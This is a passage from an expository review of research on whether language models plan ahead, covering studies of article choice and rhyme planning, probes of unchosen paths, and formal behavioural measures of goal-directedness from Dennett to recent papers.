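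Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. All the models did well when "a" was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest always chose "a" anyway, the next two were sometimes right, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

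In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that made "an" more likely. Setting these features to zero when a model had correctly chosen "an" made that choice less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

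Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct. "A" is much more common than "an" in English, so a model can output "a" by default and needs information about the noun mainly when "an" is correct.

Intermediate features seem to help the "accountant" features push the output towards "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, and amplifying them did harm as often as good.

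The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers address this with a task in which the number of dogs falls from five to one, and the model has to choose between "there is" and "there are" before printing "1". The model is unlikely to store "is 1" as a single word. Some of the smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so a model can know a later word without using it to choose an earlier one.

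### Couplets in open models

Qwen-3 showed much less planning in poetry. Given 985 first lines, the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found that it usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the second line, it copied information about the sound from the end of the first line and used it to choose a rhyming word.

To test for planning, researchers intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a new one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning. The words in the middle of the second line often changed too.

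But those words did not lead up to the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the changed second lines, then asked the model to finish each while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model was as likely to produce that rhyme with the original lines as with the changed ones. Without the push, it finished the changed lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

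The researchers found a few signs of planning over shorter distances. Some features for a particular word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote a phrase containing it, such as "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase around the word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

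Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they used the difference between its average activations for two sets of lines:

change = 1.5 × (average for lines with the new rhyme − average for lines with the old rhyme)

They added this change at a single token near the end of the first line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "wing", and the model originally followed it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the change pushed the model towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

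Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. If the second line was written to lead to its rhyme, the model should often find a word with the right sound even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme also led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

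The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the push were still present, and both affected the rhyme directly. In Maar and colleagues' test, only the wording of the second line remained to influence the rhyme. A slight bias in that wording could show up in Maar and colleagues' test but make no measurable difference in Hanna and Ameisen's.

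Topic could also explain the lean. Lines ending in "light" and "night" probably share both a topic and a sound, so the average difference between two sets of lines could encode topic as well as rhyme. A line about darkness and lamps is more likely to end in "light" even if the model has not chosen an ending.

In one version of Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Copying the heads' activity from a pushed run into an ordinary one reproduced 59 to 93% of the push's effect in four examples. The heads drew information from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only near the end of the second line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's account, in which the rhyme comes into use late.

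How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes contained about upcoming tokens. In an artificial grammar, the codes mainly contained information about the next few tokens. When models had to find a path through a network of points, the codes contained information about tokens much further ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) used probes on models that were writing out their reasoning and found that the models planned precisely only a short way ahead. Both studies measured what information the activations contain, but did not show how the models use it.

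Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and a model can first reduce its error in simpler ways. During ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts "accountant", so the mistake doesn't carry over into the next prediction. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this correction and might encourage more planning. Developers train their strongest models heavily in this way, so results from small open models may not apply to them. Tracing features in very large models also requires auxiliary networks that few researchers have.

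### Planning or improvising

Nainani and colleagues (2025) asked which of the two a model was doing at each step. They took features that could affect the next token and sorted them by whether each one encoded a later token and when it mattered:

| Class | Encodes a later token? | Effect of suppressing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes | Changes the next token and others on the way, and the later token disappears |
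| Improvisation | Yes | Matters only just before the later token |
| Neither | No | May still affect grammar or formatting |
| Can't say | Yes | Unclear, because the later token is already in the prompt or the output turns to nonsense |

When given the carrot couplet, a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Claude had planned its rhyme, but Gemma improvised an acceptable one, which is a good reason not to infer planning from the quality of a poem.

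The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark. Python numbers the items in each pair from zero, so the finished code needed a "1" to pick out the second item. Features for that "1" were active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the program no longer sorted by mark.

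Of 60 tasks that the model solved, the method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. It left the other 36 unclassified, so these numbers are a poor estimate of how often the model plans. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it seemed to be aiming for two different formulas at once. Suppressing the features for a minus sign, which belonged to the wrong formula, made the model write the correct one.

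Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers, using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature in the first layer at the word "find". Given the format of their prompts, this word seems to come from "Write a function to find", which appears before the prompt names the kind of number. A model that processes text from left to right could not have planned the formula at that point. Suppressing the feature may have changed how the model interpreted the task, and therefore everything that followed.

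### Paths not chosen

A planner would often consider actions it doesn't take, and these leave no trace in its output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asks what such information would show and separates three claims that need different evidence.

Sion's terms "content", "computation" and "guidance" closely match the earlier distinction between carrying information about the future, computing a forecast and acting on it.

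Sion's experiments tested only for content. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, read descriptions of small maps with two possible first moves, A and B. Each move started a separate path with a reward at the end, and the model had to name the better move. A probe then predicted which of six candidate states lay two steps along the path the model had not chosen. Its predictions counted as correct only if they were right for both maps in a related pair, which independent guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time.

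On 293 pairs of maps, the probe scored 0.020. A simple method that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, without following any path, scored 0.195. The test failed by the criterion Sion had fixed in advance.

But later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states given explicitly in the prompt. Sion had represented each candidate by its name alone, and the probe worked much better when he used the model's activations at the point where the name appeared in its input.

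This improvement exposed a flaw in the task. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each path, so a decoder that could identify the one on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. A decoder designed to do this scored 0.818, while the improved probe scored 0.688, so the probe's success was not evidence that it was reading information specific to the unchosen path.

Sion therefore redesigned the maps. The unchosen path now forked into two continuations, B and C, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In a matching map, B and C swapped roles, while the chosen path stayed the same. The model read the names of B and C before it reached the lines that differed, so its activations at those names were identical in both maps.

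A short proof shows why this helps. Suppose a decoder receives only the model's choice, the two candidates and the activations at their names. All of these are the same in both maps, so a decoder that follows a fixed rule must give the same answer twice. The correct answers differ, so it is right exactly once if it answers B or C, and its accuracy over the pair cannot exceed 0.5. Guessing at random does not help. If the decoder answers B with probability *q* in each map, its average accuracy is

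½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½

A decoder can do better only by using something that differs between the maps, such as the model's activations just before it answers. Success would still not prove that the model had followed the unchosen path forwards, because it might have worked backwards from the rewards, or those activations might reflect the changed text in some other way.

The possible answers also explain a statistical mistake that Sion corrected before running this test:

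| Answer in first map (correct: B) | Answer in second map (correct: C) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | 0.5 |
| C | C | 0.5 |
| B | C | 1 |
| C | B | 0 |

Sion had planned to count how often the probe was right in both maps and compare this with 25%. But a probe that always changed its answer between the maps, without knowing which answer belonged to which map, would be right in both half the time. Its average accuracy would still be 0.5, so he compared average accuracy with 0.5 instead.

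In the repaired test, the probe scored 0.521 (*p* = 0.18), which is not significantly better than chance. But this time it identified a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time.

The second result is more informative than the first, but it doesn't show that the model had no information about the unchosen path. Sion used one kind of probe at one layer and one position, and the 95% interval of 0.480 to 0.557 is consistent with a small effect. When the changed lines came before the candidates' names, a probe that combined activations at the names with those just before the answer scored 0.703, so some information about the unchosen path was available in that arrangement.

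The model also may not have needed to work out the unchosen continuation, because swapping B and C never changed which first move was better. A better test of planning would use maps where the swap sometimes changes the right choice, and would then alter the model's information about one path to see whether its choice changes.

### Whether choosing "an" is planning

The experiments with "an accountant" provide evidence of content and guidance, since the model represents a later word and uses it to choose an earlier one, which is more than reactive control. People presumably choose between "a" and "an" the same way, because they need some idea of the noun before they can pick the article.

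Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" is still a very small amount of planning. The model does not need to compare what would happen after "a" with what would happen after "an", because it could have learned a fixed link from words that start with a vowel sound to "an". The Sokoban network extends routes and changes them when it meets obstacles, but nothing comparable happens between "an" and "accountant". It seems more accurate to say that the model acts on a forecast of its own next word than that it plans. The word "planning" fits the carrot couplet better because Claude had two possible endings and wrote several words to suit one of them, though there is no evidence that it compared the lines each would produce.

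Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are too strict in one respect. The second condition detects a plan only when the goal visibly changes the words before it, so failing it is weak evidence that there is no plan. A speaker who decides at the start to finish with "thank you" has a plan, but would fail the condition if the plan changed nothing else in the speech. So would a model that used "biologist" to choose "a", if it would have printed "a" by default.

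In practice the conditions can also be too loose. Suppose a model counting in twos has just printed 4, and an experimenter changes its internal "4" to "10". It will now print 12, 14 and 16. The change has altered a later number and the numbers leading up to it, although the model only ever adds two. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this case because the changed representation is of the present number. But a probe trained to predict later numbers would read them from that same representation, so an experimenter could easily mistake it for a plan. Forcing the model to print 6 next would help to distinguish counting from planning. A model that only adds two would continue to 8, whereas a model with a stored destination should still adjust its output to reach that destination.

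A shared topic can cause similar confusion. A representation of the sea might make a model write "ship" early in a sentence and "whale" at the end, without either word influencing the choice of the other. Agreement between article and noun helps separate the two explanations because it depends on the exact word. "Accountant" and "bookkeeper" share a topic, but one takes "an" and the other takes "a". Maar and colleagues tested pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, pushing the answer towards one noun shifted the article towards the form that noun needs before the noun appeared, which a general topic is unlikely to explain.

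A revaluation test could show how flexibly a model uses the later word. The prompt could describe, without examples, an invented dialect in which "a" comes before vowels and "an" before consonants. A model with a fixed link from "accountant" to "an" would still write "an", while a model that worked out which article the coming noun required would switch to "a". In the second case, suppressing the model's "accountant" features should make "a" less likely.

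## Measures of goal-directedness

A system can forecast events without pursuing any outcome, and it may be able to pursue an outcome it does not forecast. Goal-directedness is the degree to which an outcome explains a system's behaviour and the behaviour adapts to achieve that outcome. Researchers have tried to measure both parts, mostly without looking inside the system.

### The intentional stance

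Many of these measures go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses an alarm clock's springs and gears to predict when it will ring. It is easier to take the design stance and assume that the clock will work as designed, ringing at the time shown on its dial.

The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires.

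Dennett raised a problem with his own account. One could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that this adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. So attributing a goal has to predict behaviour better than some alternative does, and the formal measures differ partly in which alternative they use.

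### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) moved a triangle around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. They then calculated whether its path looked more like that of an "agent", which pursues goals, or a "device", which follows simple rules.

A device follows a rule that chooses the next move from the last move and whatever is in the square ahead. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of square (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons), so a rule has to cover 24 situations. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons. Both may make mistakes at some rate.

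Orseau and colleagues averaged the predictions of all the device hypotheses, and separately those of all the agent hypotheses. If *D* and *A* are the probabilities that these two averages give to the observed moves, and both descriptions start out equally likely, then

probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The table gives −ln *D* and −ln *A* for five paths. A smaller number means a better prediction.

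| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the agent description is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable as the device description. The roundabout route to the blue balloon also looks like an agent's, because simple rules predict it even less well. Neither description predicts random moves well, but the device description does slightly better, so the probability of an agent is 8%.

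A system can look like an agent on this measure without searching through future moves. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo, which they call entirely reactive. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. The chess results suggest that such a network might look ahead internally, but the result on this measure would be the same either way.

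### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares goals with chance as ways to predict a system's behaviour. In its simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is before moving one square.

The calculation starts with a suspected goal, here worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The mouse may pursue this goal well or badly, so the next step is to find, for each level of success, the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. In this example, all these policies have the form

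chance of moving towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

When β is 0, the mouse is as likely to go either way. As β grows, it moves towards the cheese more and more reliably. The score is the average of

ln(probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the mouse's move) − ln(probability by chance)

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

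0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The same calculation for other mice gives these results:

| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always moves right | 0 |

A score of 0.19 from one move is weak evidence, but scores add across moves. Over twenty moves the total would be about 3.85, so the whole record would typically be about 47 times as probable under the goal as under chance.

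The mouse that avoids cheese scores as highly as the one that seeks it, because neither is likely to behave that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give worse-than-random performance a negative score instead.

The mouse that always moves right is completely predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict its moves. The same mouse would score 0.69 if the suspected goal were to reach the right-hand square, so the result depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

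A policy also scores lower when its goal is easy to reach. One test used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As the target grew from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell, because more policies would reach the target by luck. The score stayed higher when the calculation searched for the goal that best fitted the policy. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been built to pursue.

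MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An investigator can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the distant outcome. But the score alone doesn't show whether the system is pursuing tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a means to something later.

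### Changing what actions do

A system can produce an outcome very effectively by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to Orseau and colleagues' approach, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. MacDermott and colleagues' formula seems to have the same problem. If the only alternatives are blocking the pipe and leaving it open, a rock that always blocks it gets the top score of 0.69 for stopping the flow.

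Kenton and colleagues' solution is to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is another mouse in the middle of three squares, but this time the floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

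0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should start trying to go left. It must first be able to discover the change, for instance by playing many rounds on the new ice.

Two further changes show what the mouse is adapting for. If the experimenter gives the mouse the cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's moves no longer affect anything, it should stop adapting altogether. This second check excludes systems whose rules change for unrelated reasons, such as a thermostat whose setting drifts as its parts wear out.

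### Where the system ends

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making it even colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

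The same reasoning applies to the bacteria that switch on their maltose genes when exposed to lactose. If maltose no longer followed lactose, a single cell would presumably keep switching them on, but an evolving population can lose the response, as the laboratory lines grown without maltose did.

| System | Change in what its action does | Does its policy adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No |
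| Thermostat and its designers | The heater cools the room | Yes, in the next design |
| Single bacterium | Preparing for maltose becomes wasteful | Presumably not |
| Evolving population of bacteria | Preparing for maltose becomes wasteful | Yes, over generations |
| Trained network with fixed weights | Its moves have different effects | Usually not |
| Network and its training process | Its moves have different effects | Yes, after retraining |

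To complete the test on the population, an experimenter would create conditions in which the maltose proteins take no resources to make and provide no benefit. The early response should then change only through random mutation.

Any goal the population has is harder to identify. Selection favours cells that leave more descendants than their neighbours, even if those cells harm the population. A mutant that grew faster by poisoning its surroundings could spread until every cell died. If an evolving population has a goal in this sense, it is closer to making more copies of the fastest-reproducing cells than to survival.

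Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This seems to explain why the bacterium's response is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the bacterium itself pursues anything. Before applying the test, one therefore has to specify whether the system includes the process that made the bacterium.

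The last two rows of the table also need care when applied to language models. A model with fixed weights can still change its behavior when its prompt describes a new situation. If someone tells it that the command "up" now moves it down, it may reverse its commands without retraining, and would then pass the test on its own.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and the goal, and chose one step at a time after writing out some reasoning.

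On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring particular directions.

The model also reached the goal every time when it first had to fetch a key and open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key, compared with at most about half of random moves on an open grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

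A wrong move might mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken about the grid. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. The probe identified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly. The positions it predicted for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it often missed walls.

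Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map. However, shifting the goal on a map will make some wrong moves right by accident, and they give no figure for how often this would happen. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better (87% on average) than the decoded map (82.5%). The model could reread the real grid while it reasoned, so it may not have relied on the decoded map.

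The researchers also tried to decode the next ten moves. Their best decoder identified the next move 41.5% of the time from activations before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning worked better. The decoder got the first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. That comparison overstates the decoder's success a little, because routes tend to continue in the same direction and rarely double back. Even a decoder that knew nothing about the grid could therefore beat random guessing.

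The map also became harder to read from the model's activations after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the layout and the longer route to representing the next action. A simpler possibility is that the model had often just written down its chosen move, which would make that move easy to read.

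Their interventions leave the role of the map uncertain. They replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. So the probes show that information about the map and the coming moves is present, but not that the model uses it at those positions.

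Rotating a grid changes where things are, but "up" still moves the model up. Kenton and colleagues' test would be a useful addition. Changing what the commands do, and telling the model about the change, would show whether it chooses commands for their effects.

### Using the abilities a model has

Failing at a task can reflect a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure effort separately. They compared a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

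goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one test of goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. A randomly chosen pair would be 15 centimetres high on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres but averages only 16.5. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly and could average only 16 centimetres would score 1 if it did so.

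To find out what each model could achieve, the researchers asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

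The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one that recorded whether they rebuilt a tower after it fell, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But a model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that aimed for a short answer as well as a tall tower would take fewer measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. All eight models are also well behind current ones, so the results are better evidence about the method than about today's systems.

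### Facts about the system or about the description

A common objection is that goals exist only in an observer's description. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the intentional stance roughly as the view that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agency by whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world. This definition is so broad that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing that world.

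Dennett wrote that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they did not see that many other movements, by many other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

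Dennett developed this reply in *Real Patterns* (1991). *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* describes his view as resting on whether data can be compressed. The description "It took a shortest route to the magenta balloon" is shorter than a list of the triangle's moves, and anyone who knows the grid can recover most of the moves from it.

Even so, whether a goal-based description scores best depends on which descriptions are compared. In one of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. When they allowed only agents with a single fixed goal, the device description scored better, with 64.5 against 92.1 (lower is better). When they allowed agents to change goals, the agent description scored better for the same path, with 30.3 against 64.5. Kenton and colleagues' test has a similar limitation, because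 whether something counts as a goal or as a means can depend on which variables the investigator includes.

A goal-directedness score is relative to the investigator's choice of system boundary, possible goals and alternative explanations, but it isn't arbitrary. Once those choices are fixed, two people should get the same score, just as they should get the same speed for a passenger once they have agreed whether to measure it against the train or the ground.

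Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule, that we are entitled to explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites cases that have nothing simpler in common. He imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it is trying to get food. Another animal might stalk, dig, climb or wait, depending on the circumstances. If these actions share only that each is likely to bring it food, explaining them by the goal of getting food meets Bennett's condition.

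Bennett's rule excludes thermostats and would also exclude a bacterium's response to lactose. It is a good way to decide when talk of goals is useful. Bennett also disagreed with Dennett's claim that an animal's goals depend on what evolution selected its features for. People recognised goals in animals long before anyone had a theory of evolution, and Bennett argued that an animal's goals depend on how it would behave in different environments. On that view, the evolutionary history that lets a bacterial population pass Kenton and colleagues' test would not give a single bacterium a goal.

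### Goals without forecasts

None of the behavioural measures requires a forecast inside the system. A lookup table of the heating simulator's decisions would score the same as the simulator on the measures by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues.

| Measure | Evidence it uses | Does the system need a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Whether a goal predicts behaviour usefully | No |
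| Orseau and colleagues | Whether goals predict moves better than simple rules | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How much better than chance a goal predicts moves | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether policy adapts when actions have new effects | No, if the system can adapt by trial and error |
| Everitt and colleagues | Performance compared with ability | No |
| Arghal and colleagues' plan decoding | Whether activations contain later moves | It looks for information about later moves, but does not show that the model uses it |

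Kenton and colleagues' test comes closest to requiring a model of the future. A bacterial population can still pass it, because cells with the wrong response leave fewer descendants, but the population's policy changes only after the new consequences have occurred. The heating simulator can adapt before then. If the heater became half as powerful and an engineer corrected that number in the simulator, it would schedule a second hour of heating before the family had a cold evening. Revaluation tests are stricter because they require a system to change its behavior before it experiences the new consequences.

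Forecasting does not require a goal. A program that predicts tomorrow's rain perfectly but cannot affect it scores zero for goal-directedness toward rain on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.
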